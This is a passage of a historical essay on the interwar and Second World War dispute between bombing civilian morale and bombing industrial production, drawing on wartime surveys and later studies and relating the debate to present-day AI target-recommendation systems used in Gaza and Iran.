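# Morale or production: what the strategic bombing dispute means for AI-generated military and cyber targets

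## Strategic bombing, its two schools, and AI targeting systems

Strategic bombing is bombing meant to defeat a state by attacking its economy, government or population rather than its forces at the front. *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942* (Thin, 2008) quotes the British official historians, who define it as direct attack on the enemy state to deprive it of "the means or the will to continue the war". Between the world wars, air forces disagreed about which to attack. Some airmen wanted to break civilian morale, meaning people's willingness to keep working for the war and supporting it. Others wanted to stop production by bombing the factories, fuel and transport that armies depend on. The disagreement has become practical again since 2023 because armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose and rank places to strike.

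*Collections* (2022), a historian's introduction to strategic bombing on the blog ACOUP, calls air power tactical when it helps win a battle on the ground, and operational when it shapes the movement of armies, for instance by cutting bridges and railways. It counts bombing as strategic only when the aim is to change the enemy's policy or to win the war by bombing alone.

### The deadlock on land

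On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army suffered 57,470 casualties. Farquhar (2023), in *Kick the Tires and Light the Fires*, a US Air Force textbook, uses this figure to explain why the next generation of officers looked for any way to fight that avoided trenches. Bombers could fly over the front to attack the cities and factories behind it. German airships and later Gotha aeroplanes had bombed British cities. After a public outcry, the government turned to General Jan Smuts, who recommended a separate air force and predicted that devastating enemy industry and cities from the air might become "the principal operations of war". Britain created the Royal Air Force (RAF) in April 1918.

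Aircraft lagged far behind the idea of strategic bombing. The Farman F.50, one of the most advanced Allied bombers of 1918, had a range of 260 miles and carried 704 pounds of bombs. Airmen also had no method for choosing targets. According to *The Evolution of Air Force Targeting* (Glock, 1994), the main criticism in the American survey of the war's bombing was that nobody had worked out in advance which industries mattered most to Germany's fighting power. The surveyors wanted a study of how industries depended on one another, followed by a decision about which factories to destroy.

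### Morale

In *The Command of the Air*, the Italian general Giulio Douhet (1921) argued that an air force should first stop the enemy from flying and then bomb cities with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas until the people's resistance collapsed. For this to work, the bombers had to get through, the bombs had to land on target and do enough damage, and the survivors had to force their government to make peace. Douhet expected bombing to change people's behaviour as well as their attitudes. Workers who saw one machine shop destroyed, even with few deaths, would scatter, and the plant would stop. According to *Collections*, all of these assumptions failed in the Second World War.

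Douhet supported the argument with a calculation. A hundred kilograms of bomb filling destroys a circle 25 metres in radius. A circle 250 metres in radius has a hundred times the area, so it needs ten tons of filling. Metal casings double the weight to 20 tons, which a squadron of ten aircraft can carry at two tons each. A fleet of 1,000 bombers has 100 such squadrons, and if half of them fly on a given day, they can destroy 50 areas of this size. Accuracy hardly mattered, since Douhet thought small targets were not worth attacking. But the calculation doesn't cover how the bombed population would respond. Douhet expected people's resistance to collapse, and in 1928 predicted that 300 tons of bombs on civilian centres could end a war in a month. *Collections* calls the link from bombing to collapse and peace a wholly untested assumption. Douhet also called the choice of targets the most delicate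 operation of air warfare, but Farquhar notes that the chapter with the calculation gives little detail about them.

Hugh Trenchard, head of the RAF from 1919 to 1930, held a more guarded version of the same belief. He asserted that the moral effect of bombing outweighed the material effect by twenty to one, a ratio that the historian Heather Venable, in *#BookReview*, describes as "seemingly wrought out of thin air". Trenchard had commanded the force that bombed Germany in 1918, yet according to Jordan, in *Development of Air Power in World War 1*, he wrote in his diary on Armistice Day that it had been a waste of resources.

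The RAF's internal papers show how little morale targets and production targets could differ. In July 1923 T. C. R. Higgins, a senior officer at the Air Ministry, wanted to state openly that the RAF would bomb civilians to cause panic. J. M. Steel, the deputy chief of the air staff, agreed that panic would be valuable but insisted on attacking military objectives near populated areas, "which will produce the moral effect we require". Trenchard sided with Steel. In a memorandum of May 1928 he named munitions factories, docks, railways and communications as the targets, and rejected bombing a city indiscriminately solely to terrorise its people. He called frightening munition workers into staying at home "an entirely different matter". Thin, who reprints these papers, concludes that area bombing, the bombing of a whole town or district instead of a particular plant, was central to British thinking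 from 1917, though careful wording concealed it. The 1923 exchange is good evidence for that view, but Thin concedes that a short search of the archives cannot settle it.

### The industrial web

American airmen looked for bottlenecks in the enemy's economy. In November 1917 Edgar Gorrell, a young officer in the US air service, proposed to stop the German artillery by bombing the few factories that made its shells. The Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army's airmen worked out their doctrine, turned this into a general theory. Donald Wilson, who lectured there in 1933 and 1934, described a modern economy as a closely knit web that would collapse if it lost a few essential strands, perhaps only transport, electric power and steel. Each of these is a target system, a set of linked installations that an air force attacks together for one effect. The method was precision bombing, which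 meant aiming at particular installations. Under ideal conditions, Farquhar writes, the new Norden bombsight could put one bomb of a load within 100 feet of the target from 21,000 feet, while the rest fell in a wider pattern. A more serious problem was that the theory depended on picking the right strands. Haywood Hansell, who taught at the school, later admitted that it lacked the competence to identify them in a real enemy's economy.

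The two schools overlapped. Wilson thought the collapse of morale after an industrial web was broken might be sufficient on its own. Both he and Trenchard could have listed a railway workshop as a target, but Trenchard would have judged the raid by how many workers stayed away, and Wilson by how many trains stopped running. Strategists now distinguish coercion by punishment, which works by hurting civilians, from coercion by denial, which works by making the enemy's military plan unworkable. A target list alone does not show which kind of coercion its makers intend.

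Both schools had an interest in showing that bombing could win wars alone, because that would justify giving air forces their own budgets and independence from the army. *Collections* points out that no other use of aircraft supported that case as well. *From Douhet to Drones, Air Warfare, and the Evolution of Targeting* (Osinga and Roorda, 2015) likewise lists competition between the services for scarce resources among the influences on targeting.

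| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | Douhet publishes *The Command of the Air* | Farquhar |
| July 1923 | British air staff argue over attacking civilians directly | Thin |
| May 1928 | Trenchard sets out the RAF's war aim for the other service chiefs | Thin |
| 1933–34 | Wilson lectures on the industrial web | Farquhar |
| 1935 | Britain tests radar; Boeing flies the prototype of the B-17 bomber | *Collections*; Farquhar |
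| 1940 | Germany begins the Blitz, its bombing of British cities | *Collections* |
| February 1942 | An order makes the morale of German civilians, above all industrial workers, the RAF's primary object | Thin |
| December 1942 | The US sets up the Committee of Operations Analysts, its first single body for selecting air targets | Glock |
| May–November 1944 | Allied bombers raid the oil plant at Leuna again and again | *Collections* |
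| February 1945 | British and American bombers destroy much of Dresden, killing 25,000 to 40,000 people by Thin's estimate | Thin |

### How an air force chooses a target

Smith, in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, follows US military doctrine in defining targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a suitable response to each. The official US procedure is a cycle of six phases. This section divides the work slightly differently, into seven steps, to help compare the 1940s with the present, and uses Gorrell's shell factories as the example.

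1. Someone sets an aim. Gorrell wanted to leave the German armies without the supplies they needed to fight. Air forces do sometimes skip this step. Forty-one days into NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, staff at the operations centre were still inferring their goals from President Clinton's public statements, Smith reports.
2. Planners form a theory of effect, the chain of causes by which they expect the destruction of a target to bring about the aim. In Gorrell's case, the shells come from a few factories, bombs wreck the factories, the guns run out, and the army cannot hold.
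3. Analysts draw up a target list, the set of places or people they nominate for attack.
4. Analysts identify each target, checking that the building at the given spot really is a shell factory and still makes shells. In the Korean War a headquarters group nominated 220 targets, and according to Glock a fifth of them did not exist.
5. A person with the authority to do so approves or rejects the target, weighing its military value against the likely harm to civilians. If a machine made the recommendation, automation bias becomes a danger here: people tend to accept such recommendations without enough checking.
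6. Aircraft, missiles or other weapons strike.
7. Analysts carry out damage assessment, finding out what the strike hit and what effect it had. These are separate questions, since a factory without a roof may go on making shells. In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq the assessors fell so far behind that air planners could hardly tell what progress they were making.

Good work later in the sequence does not correct an early error. If the German army had large stocks of shells, or could get them elsewhere, a perfect strike on a correctly identified factory would have changed little at the front. An economy's cushion consists of such stocks, spare capacity and substitutes. The time available to check a target also matters. Planners can prepare what Smith calls deliberate targets months before a campaign, while dynamic targets, such as a moving missile launcher, appear during the fighting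 and leave far less time.

### Software that makes lists

A targeting system is software that gathers intelligence, proposes or ranks targets and passes them to people for approval. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute, classes the Israeli army's versions as decision-support systems, which assist commanders and analysts, and contrasts them with the "killer robots" of popular discussion. Israel has used them at scale in Gaza since October 2023. The Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, according to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, while another tool rates people by their suspected ties to armed groups. By mid-December 2023 Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, and the army said AI was selecting many of them, Brumfiel (2023) reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*. An officer must approve any recommendation, according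 to an intelligence official cited in the NZ Herald. The United States began its campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets, was central to the targeting process, as Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, explains in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The total had passed 13,000 by 6 April, according to US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

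### When an old dispute carries over

Military writers have long explained new weapons through old ones. Douhet argued that "the surface of the earth is the coastline of the air", so a country could protect itself only by destroying the enemy's air force, just as navies protect a coast by commanding the sea rather than by spreading guns along the shore. Farquhar devotes a chapter to the influence of sea-power theory on thinking about air, space and cyber operations.

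Douhet's analogy assumed that defenders would not know where the bombers would come, and so would have to scatter their fighters over the whole country. It failed when radar let defenders locate the bombers and concentrate their fighters. Douhet was more careful about the reach of the theory than many who cite it. Pixley (2005), in *False Gospel for Airpower Strategy?*, notes that the United States was Douhet's preferred example of a country it did not fit.

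A comparison between the bomber fleets of 1943 and the software of 2026 can go wrong in the same way. A historical dispute applies to machine-made target lists if the cause that produced it is still present when software makes the list. A likeness between the two situations is not enough. On the usual account, the RAF bombed whole towns because daytime losses forced its bombers to fly at night, when crews could not find a factory, let alone hit it. Guided weapons have largely removed that cause, and with it the argument for area bombing that rested on it. If Thin is right that the RAF wanted to hit morale anyway, there was a second cause, which better aim does not remove.

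The American surveyors' complaint after the First World War, that airmen had bombed without working out how the loss of each target would weaken Germany, looks more durable. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, makes a similar objection in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. He says commanders use current AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. In July 2026 the head of the US campaign reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. O'Connor writes that Iran was still striking American forces in the region in late November.

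## Bombing civilians to break morale: the theory and the evidence

Airmen who wanted to attack morale also had a theory of how bombing would work, though they seldom wrote out all of it. The full theory has five steps.

1. Bombs kill people in a city, wreck houses and cut off water, gas and transport.
2. Fear, exhaustion and homelessness spread among the survivors.
3. Workers stay at home or leave the city, and there may be riots.
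4. The loss of production or the anger of the public puts pressure on the government to end the war.
5. The government surrenders, or it falls and a new one surrenders.

Writers in the 1940s used "morale" for both attitudes, such as fear, and behaviour, such as staying away from work. This made it easy to take evidence of misery as evidence that a workforce was about to give up.

People had expected air raids to cause panic since the First World War. *When war came home*, a history of air-raid shock in that war, describes a 1917 article in *The Lancet* whose author thought that individuals adapted to raids but that crowds were "impulsive, mobile, unstable". Between the wars, many people in Britain expected the next conflict to cause more mental than physical casualties, and a few London hospitals prepared wards for the mental casualties. *War on fear* (Burney, 2012) recounts that when the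 Blitz began, these patients did not come and the emergency stations closed.

The idea that frightened civilians would turn on their government appears most openly in a wartime broadcast to Germany made in the name of Arthur Harris, who took over RAF Bomber Command in February 1942. The speaker promised to "scourge the Third Reich from end to end" if Germans did not overthrow their leaders. British newspapers printed a translation, and according to Airminded's *You have no chance* (2011), many people took it as a statement of Harris's aims. Harris wrote in his memoirs that he had never said or approved any of it.

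### The case for bombing cities in 1942

The best argument for area bombing was that the RAF could hardly bomb Germany any other way. After the fall of France, Britain had no army in western Europe, and bombers were its only means of striking at Germany itself. They flew at night and navigated badly. According to the Butt Report of August 1941, fewer than a third of the aircraft that dropped their bombs came within five miles of the target. A large town was about the smallest target such a force could expect to hit. On this view, bombs that missed the factory would still land on workers' houses, tram lines or gas mains, and the damage would hurt production as well as morale.

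In September 1941 the air staff calculated from the damage to British cities that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns of more than 100,000 people. Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, argued that such a force could win the war in six months. When Churchill doubted this, the staff claimed only that bombing would weaken Germany enough for British forces to return to the continent. This claim is much easier to defend because it does not depend on the German public acting against its government.

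The Air Ministry issued the Area Bombing Directive on 14 February 1942. Its main targets were industrial areas within about 350 miles of the bomber base at Mildenhall, roughly the range of Gee, a new radio navigation aid. Essen was first on the list, which also included Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne. An appendix mentioned dockyards and aircraft factories, so Portal wrote the next day to make clear that the aiming points were to be "the built up areas, and not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". Bombers attacked Essen on the night of 8 March.

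### Lord Cherwell's minute

Six weeks after the directive, Churchill's chief scientific adviser supplied a calculation to support it. Frederick Lindemann, a physicist who had become Lord Cherwell, sent the prime minister a short minute on 30 March 1942. It later became known as the "dehousing" paper. The sum goes as follows:

- Raids on Birmingham, Hull and other towns showed that one ton of bombs on a built-up area demolishes 20 to 40 dwellings and drives 100 to 200 people from their homes.
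- A bomber makes nearly 14 flights before it is lost and carries about three tons each time, so it drops about 40 tons in its life. If all of that falls on built-up areas, 4,000 to 8,000 people lose their homes.
- British factories would turn out about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. Together they would drop 400,000 tons.
- If half of that hits built-up areas, the total is 200,000 tons, or 20 to 40 million people homeless.
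- In 1938 a little over 22 million Germans, about a third of the population, lived in 58 towns of more than 100,000 inhabitants.

Cherwell concluded that the great majority of these 22 million would lose their homes. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that every ton of bombs would hit houses that were still standing, even after repeated raids on the same town.

Cherwell had far less evidence for the rest of the minute, which concerns attitudes. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their home more than having friends or even relatives killed. People in Hull had shown signs of strain, he noted, with only a tenth of the houses demolished. He argued that Britain could do ten times as much harm to each of the 58 towns, and that there seemed little doubt this "would break the spirit of the people". He granted that his arithmetic depended on getting half the bombs into built-up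 areas, but added that he had left out the bombers the United States had promised and the damage to factories and communications. He did not explain how people with broken spirits would get Hitler to surrender.

Cherwell's minute was timely for the RAF, because the other services wanted its resources. A. V. Hill, a physiologist and member of parliament, had told the House of Commons that the worst month of the Blitz reduced British production by about as much as the Easter holidays did. In a minute to Churchill of 6 April 1942, Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, called Cherwell's calculation "simple, clear and convincing", provided that Britain could build the bombers. In a minute of 2 April 1942, J. W. Baker of the Air Ministry compared Cherwell's estimate with another officer's, found little difference, and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough for decisive damage.

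Sir Henry Tizard, a leading government scientist, challenged the inputs to Cherwell's calculation. He expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, did not think the new navigation aids would be ready before 1943, and thought at most a quarter of the bombs would land on target. With these numbers, Cherwell's method gives 70,000 tons and 7 to 14 million people homeless, about a third of the original figure. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who directed operational research for the navy, put the overestimate at 600 per cent. The bombing went on for three more years, and the Americans joined it. By the end of the war about 7.5 million Germans had lost their homes, which was much closer to the critics' estimates than to Cherwell's.

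But the dispute was mostly about quantity. Tizard told Cherwell in a minute of 20 April 1942 that the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. In a letter to Sinclair the same day, he accepted the policy in principle and asked for it to be carried out on a much larger scale. Cherwell replied to Tizard on 22 April that even on Tizard's low figures the bombing would be catastrophic for Germany. Sinclair conceded in a letter to Tizard on 30 April that only a much stronger Bomber Command could be decisive, but he thought that bombing could already help alongside other operations. Tizard also argued that the one real benefit of strategic bombing was to tie down German defences, and that a smaller offensive would do this just as well. This objection was stronger than his objection to the numbers, because it would have held even if all 10,000 bombers had been ready on time.

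### The survey of Hull and Birmingham

Cherwell's remarks about Hull drew on a survey whose final report came nine days later. Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist who had been studying the effects of bomb blast, proposed the survey in August 1941. He chose Hull and Birmingham because officials had an almost complete count of the bombs that had fallen there and he considered them typical of ports and manufacturing towns. Burney reconstructs the work from Zuckerman's papers. Between November 1941 and January 1942, the team set out to interview about 900 randomly chosen Hull dock workers. The psychiatrist Russell Fraser looked for neurosis mainly in behaviour, such as changes in sleep, drinking and smoking. Since the raids came at night, he counted unusual anxiety by day as a sign of neurosis. Hundreds of Hull schoolchildren also wrote essays about what they had done in the raids, but nobody read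 most of them.

Zuckerman and his co-author, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, reported on 8 April 1942 that there was no evidence of a breakdown of morale in either town. They found no panic and no measurable effect on health. They described "trekking", in which people left Hull every evening to sleep outside it, as "a considered response to the situation", though newspapers and officials had treated it as a sign of failing morale. People who trekked could be frightened and still return to work in the morning.

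Zuckerman later complained that Cherwell had told Churchill "the very reverse of what we had stated". This is a little unfair. According to the last sentence of the survey report, a complete breakdown of a town's life and work would probably require raiding "of the order of 5 times greater" than anything Britain had experienced. Cherwell was proposing ten times the damage done at Hull. In a letter to *The Times* of 27 April 1961, Bernal recalled that Cherwell took the steadiness of Birmingham as a sign that German cities would need much heavier bombing. Cherwell seems to have known that morale had held and to have extrapolated to heavier bombing, but he had no evidence to extrapolate from. Burney found the "5 times" sentence word for word in earlier drafts, with a blank space where the number would go, and Zuckerman later would not defend the estimate as an established fact.

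The survey had its own weaknesses. The Ministry of Pensions feared that asking about neuroses would cause them and lead to compensation claims. To overcome its objections, Zuckerman promised that the study would not give anyone the impression that neurosis was a natural result of air raids. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people in Hull suffered little, but better evidence that they kept working, because a mass refusal to work would have been hard to overlook in a port.

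### What bombing did to German morale

In June and July 1945, interviewers questioned 3,711 German civilians in 34 towns for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947). Some of the towns had never been bombed, while others had been hit with tens of thousands of tons of bombs. The interviewers used two questionnaires. The first, used only in bombed towns, covered the raids directly. The second covered the war in general, with questions about bombing left to the end. The table gives answers from the second questionnaire, grouped by the average tonnage dropped per town.

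| Bombing | Average tons per town | High morale (index of attitudes and some behaviour) | Believed leaders wanted what was best for the people | Willing to surrender unconditionally | Average days off work in 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56% | 62% | 51% | 17 |
| Light | about 500 | 51% | 52% | 54% | 22 |
| Medium | about 6,000 | 42% | 44% | 59% | 21 |
| Heavy | about 30,000 | 44% | 48% | 59% | 24 |

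Bombing lowered morale, but the first 500 tons lowered the morale index by five points, the next 5,500 by nine, and a further 24,000 did not lower it at all. Trust in the leaders was slightly higher in the most heavily bombed towns than in those with medium bombing. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey offered two explanations. People with the lowest morale tended to leave after the first heavy raids, so the interviewers did not find them there. Those who stayed became apathetic, which made them easier for the regime to control. The Survey concluded that a given weight of bombs would have lowered morale most if the bombers had spread it over as many towns as possible. Cherwell had assumed instead that ten times the destruction would do ten times the harm.

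He was also wrong about how much damage to houses affected morale. Of the people who had lost nothing, 59 per cent had high morale, compared with 53 per cent of those with only property damage and 35 per cent of the worst-hit group, which included people who had been injured or had a casualty in the immediate family. Deaths and injuries affected morale far more than damage to buildings, which weakens the case for dehousing as a milder policy.

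Germans answering an occupying power's interviewers had reason to play down their loyalty to the regime. That would distort the levels in these figures but should affect all the towns alike, and the Survey itself considered comparisons more reliable than absolute percentages. The gaps between towns in the table probably understate the total effect of bombing, because towns that weren't bombed still had alarms, evacuees and news from elsewhere, and 88 per cent of people there named bombing as the hardest thing civilians had to bear. On the other hand, the heaviest raids fell on large industrial cities where many workers had disliked the Nazis from the start, so not all of the hostility there came from bombing.

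The findings do count against another popular belief, that bombing unites a people behind its leaders. Psychologists and social scientists judged 500 interviews, each as a whole, and found a temporary rise in morale in only 2 per cent and a permanent rise in none. Germans directed much of their anger at their own government. But one informant in Hamburg said that the middle classes moved closer to the Nazis after raids, because only a victorious war could give them back what they had lost.

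### Low spirits and continued work

By the beginning of 1944, about three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost. A majority told the interviewers that at some point they had not wanted to go on. Yet Germany fought for well over another year and its factories did not stop in 1944, so these attitudes did not turn directly into behaviour.

Absence from work did rise. In September 1944 German plants lost about 15 per cent of planned hours from all causes, though less than four points of this came directly from air raids. By comparison, absence at eleven British war plants averaged 7.4 per cent during the raids of spring 1941. For the last months of the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that extra absence took at least another 15 per cent of scheduled hours, and that output per hour fell by more than 10 per cent among those who did turn up. Morale accounted for a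 substantial part of these losses, but the Survey could not say how much, because workers who had lost their tram line would be absent whatever their morale. Results varied greatly between firms. The Krupp works in Essen, the first city on the 1942 list, reported that unauthorised absence stayed at 2 per cent or less to the end of the war. The Survey judged that lower morale had a real but not crucial effect on war production.

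Open resistance was rarer still. Of 58 industrial informants in five heavily bombed cities, 29 described more or less widespread hostility to the regime among workers, but only four knew of specific acts of sabotage. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, arrested about one German adult in 1,200 for political or religious offences in 1944. Fear of the police and habit largely explain why hostility stayed private. People who expected nothing from the future still went to work, partly because they had always done so and partly because they no longer had the energy to do anything else.

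The Survey did offer one argument in the morale school's favor. It said that the Allies could have measured attitudes during the war, through captured letters and prisoners, and used the results to guide both bombing and propaganda. The effect might then have been "appreciably greater, perhaps even crucial". Nobody tried this, so the claim is a guess. It also concerns how far morale could have fallen, while the German evidence suggests that morale was already very low and that the difficulty was in turning low morale into an effect on the war.

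### The economists' argument against Berlin

American economists in London's Economic Objectives Unit, which advised the US bomber force on targets, had reached much the same view in 1944 without the interviews. When someone proposed that the Americans join the RAF's massive attacks on Berlin to end the war early, the unit answered with a paper, which Rostow reprints in part in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*.

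Its first argument was that the bombers could not wreck many cities quickly enough to turn local disasters into a national breakdown. Hamburg had been unusually well placed for this kind of attack, the bombers' losses had been low, and the raids had been concentrated and continuous, yet the Germans had coped. Berlin was a worse target because of its location, its size and the construction of its buildings. The unit also suspected that the rest of Germany would take "some modest pleasure" in Berlin's troubles. A secret police report of January 1943 from Krefeld, a Rhineland town that the RAF had bombed early on, had already described great satisfaction that the "loud-mouthed Berliners" were being bombed again.

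The more important argument was that German leaders had kept control and production going in France and northern Italy, where almost the whole population opposed them, and there was no reason to think they would manage worse at home. Supporters of the Berlin plan liked to recall Germany's collapse from within in 1918, but the economists had studied German official papers and concluded that it began when Ludendorff, who was directing the army, and others saw that they had lost in the field and would run out of men and materials. Civilian morale had not been decisive, even though conditions in 1918 were far more favourable to a revolt. Food was very short, police controls were lax, parliament had a vocal peace party, and President Wilson's Fourteen Points offered most Germans an easy way out. The paper predicted that collapse would again come "from the top", and for military reasons.

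The economists had a stake in the outcome, because their whole job was to support precision bombing and a decision to bomb Berlin would have taken aircraft away from it. But their forecast was largely right. No popular uprising forced the government to make peace in 1945, and Germany surrendered after Allied armies had overrun most of the country. If anything, the economists were too optimistic, since Hitler did not give up even when Germany's military position was beyond recovery.

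### Evidence from other wars

Evidence from one country under one dictatorship cannot settle a general question, but the political scientist Robert Pape compared a series of bombing campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996). The book is about coercion, by which Pape means changing what a state does by changing what it stands to lose or gain, without having to defeat it. SAASS Wiki's *Robert Pape, Bombing to Win (1996)* summarizes the book in two points: punishment does not work, while denial is much more effective, and planners should know the mechanism by which they expect to get a political result. Pape also describes two other strategies: risk, which threatens civilians with gradually increasing harm, and decapitation, which targets the leadership. According to War on the Rocks, critics often found these categories too mechanistic.

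Japan illustrates the critics' point, because it suffered punishment and denial at the same time and its surrender cannot show which one worked. Air University's *Bombing to Win* argues, against Pape, that punishment ended the Pacific war. American firebombing of Tokyo killed an estimated 100,000 people and drove a seventh of the population out of the city. Yet the article also notes a disagreement over whether the raids were aimed at the Japanese people or at the small workshops scattered among their homes, and it counts the mining of Japanese harbours as part of the same bombing effort. Mines stop fuel and ore as well as food, so they hinder production as well as punish civilians.

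A statistical comparison can help a little here, because it includes campaigns in which the two did not go together. Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) examines every attempt at coercion by air power from 1917 to 1999. They counted 53 cases, of which 19 (36 per cent) succeeded, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). They used a probit model, which estimates how each of several factors changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Success was more likely when the target's armed forces were more vulnerable, but greater vulnerability of civilians made no difference. The type of regime under attack did not matter either, and attempts failed more often when the attacker demanded a change of leadership.

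With 53 cases, the study could easily miss a real but modest effect of civilian vulnerability. The cases are also far from a random sample, because attackers choose whom to threaten and when. Still, the result counts against the morale school, which expected a large effect. The finding about leadership is also relevant to Germany. The Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, and the broadcast in Harris's name told Germans to overthrow their rulers, so bombing had to support about the hardest demand an attacker can make.

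### Bombing and resistance in Nazi Germany

The best recent evidence for the morale school comes from German court records. *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2020) compares treason cases with the bombing of German towns. The data, as described in their VoxEU summary, *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII*, cover 640 cases with about 2,000 defendants and the monthly volume of bombing in 1,024 places. Resistance was markedly more likely where more bombs had fallen and where BBC reception was clearer.

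Simply comparing towns would be misleading, because the Allies bombed big industrial cities, which had more opponents of the regime to begin with. The researchers therefore used differences in bombing caused by the weather, which had nothing to do with the inhabitants' politics, so the comparison works somewhat like an experiment. Towns that were bombed more because of the weather also saw more opposition. The abstract of *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* also reports that fighter pilots from bombed-out cities performed markedly worse.

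This is stronger evidence than the 1945 interviews because it concerns behaviour rather than what people told the victors. But court records count only the people the police caught. If the police searched harder in towns that had just been bombed, some of the increase would reflect their effort. The pilots' results don't have this weakness, because the police played no part in them.

The effect was small. Two thousand defendants in a country of about 70 million is roughly one person in 35,000, few enough for the regime to deal with. Because it feared a repeat of the 1918 revolution, the regime sent all resistance cases from 1943 onward to the People's Court, which it had staffed with Nazi judges. Adena and her co-authors give this crackdown as one reason why there was no revolution. Bombing did produce opposition, as the morale school had predicted, but that opposition had almost no effect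 on whether Germany stayed in the war.

### The link that fails

In Germany, the first three steps of the chain held reasonably well, but the fourth failed. Bombing made people frightened and hopeless. Some of them worked less and a few resisted, but this did not put enough pressure on the government to change its policy.

Britain had elections and a free opposition, but the Blitz did not push it towards peace. This counts against the idea that repression is what stops bombed civilians from forcing their governments to give in, and that bombing might therefore work against a government that cannot police its people or has to win elections. Horowitz and Reiter's finding on regime type is consistent with the British case. A government that answers to voters may be easier to pressure, but the voters have to want peace on the enemy's terms. People under bombardment may blame their leaders for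 poor shelters without wanting them to surrender.

The terms on offer probably matter more. In 1918 most Germans could imagine a tolerable peace. After 1943 they faced unconditional surrender, and the officials who would have had to give in could expect trial or death. Punishment is more likely to work when the demand is small and the people who have to concede will survive conceding, though an attacker in that position may not need to bomb cities at all.

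Bombing civilians could also work by giving leaders who already know they are losing a reason to stop fighting sooner. This is the most plausible argument that punishment worked against Japan, and it doesn't rely on frightened workers or angry crowds. Leaders would make the decision, as the economists in London had expected for Germany, and it would depend on a military defeat that other operations had already brought about.

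## Bombing industry to stop production: the theory and the evidence

The case for bombing industry is that an army without fuel or shells has to stop fighting, whether or not civilians put pressure on their government. But planners have to know far more about the enemy than they would to attack morale, above all how long its stocks and substitutes would last and how soon a shortage would affect troops at the front.

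The industrial-web theory of the Air Corps Tactical School covered these questions only in outline. The War Department did not let the school gather intelligence on foreign economies, so in 1936 its students and instructors studied the north-eastern United States. They concluded that 100 well-placed bombs could shut down 75 per cent of the region's generating capacity. *The Question of What to Target* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) calls this estimate overly optimistic. When war came, American planners sought information from New York banks that had invested in Germany and still had blueprints and production schedules.

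### The Committee of Operations Analysts

In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, asked when bombing would have weakened Germany enough for an invasion of western Europe. The job of answering went to the Committee of Operations Analysts, a group of officers, officials and prominent civilians, including a banker from J. P. Morgan and a historian from Princeton. According to *The CBO Plan*, part of the official American history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, no one on the committee specialised in industrial engineering or management.

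For each German industry, the committee asked how much of the product Germany needed at minimum, how much it could make, and what stocks or substitutes it had. It also asked how long the loss of a plant would take to affect the front, and how large a force the attack would require.

Minimum need was especially hard to estimate, because people in an industry tend to assume that all its output is necessary. American railway experts had told air intelligence officers that any cut in capacity would seriously hurt the US war effort. After further study, the officers estimated that the country could lose almost a third of its railway capacity without harm.

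The committee reported in March 1943. It could not give Arnold a date, because it did not know how many bombers there would be or how accurately they would bomb. It recommended heavy damage to "a few really essential industries" over light damage to many, and thought that destroying about sixty targets and keeping them out of action might paralyse the enemy's war effort. Aircraft factories headed its list of target systems, followed by ball bearings and oil. Transport came ninth, because the committee expected railways to recover quickly unless the attack was widespread and sustained.

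The committee erred partly because it assumed that German industry worked like American industry. German firms treated machine tools as long-term investments and had plenty to spare, but the committee thought German toolmakers might be worth attacking because American manufacturers replaced their tools often and kept few in reserve. The committee also left out electric power, believing that regional grids would share out any loss. After the war the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) found that German officials had feared an attack on electric power. Destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of the country's generating capacity.

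Another mistake was to study industries one at a time. In Germany, synthetic oil, synthetic rubber and nitrogen, an ingredient of explosives, depended on one another and often shared plants. When Allied bombers attacked the oil plants in 1944, nitrogen output also fell, which nobody had planned.

### The economists' method

The Economic Objectives Unit in London, which later argued against bombing Berlin, began by studying individual factories. Its staff visited British plants that used the same processes as German ones, asked the managers which parts were most vulnerable, and eventually wrote 285 reports on where to aim. According to Rostow, who drew on the unit's war diary, British intelligence officers saw this interest in particular buildings as a sign of "undue optimism and even of faint morbidity".

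These reports could not settle which factories were worth attacking. A handbook by a civilian at the Air Ministry recommended the largest plants in a variety of industries, but the economists saw no connection between most of them. By January 1943 the unit had agreed on its own rules:

- State a military aim and fit it to the strategy and timing of the war. In *CBO Trident*, the text of the Allied bombing plan of 1943, the aim is to weaken Germany enough to permit an invasion.
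- Compare the damage to the enemy with the cost to the attacker, and allow for the ways in which a resourceful economy can shift the loss away from its armed forces.
- Attack the smallest number of targets whose destruction would achieve the aim.
- Keep attacking until the target system is crippled, and then keep it crippled.

The planners in London used these rules to revise the priorities the Allies had set at Casablanca in January 1943. They moved submarine yards down the list, narrowed the attack on aircraft mainly to single-engined fighters, and added ball bearings. They dropped oil and transport for the time being because the Allies still had too few bombers for so many targets.

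### How long a shortage takes to reach the front

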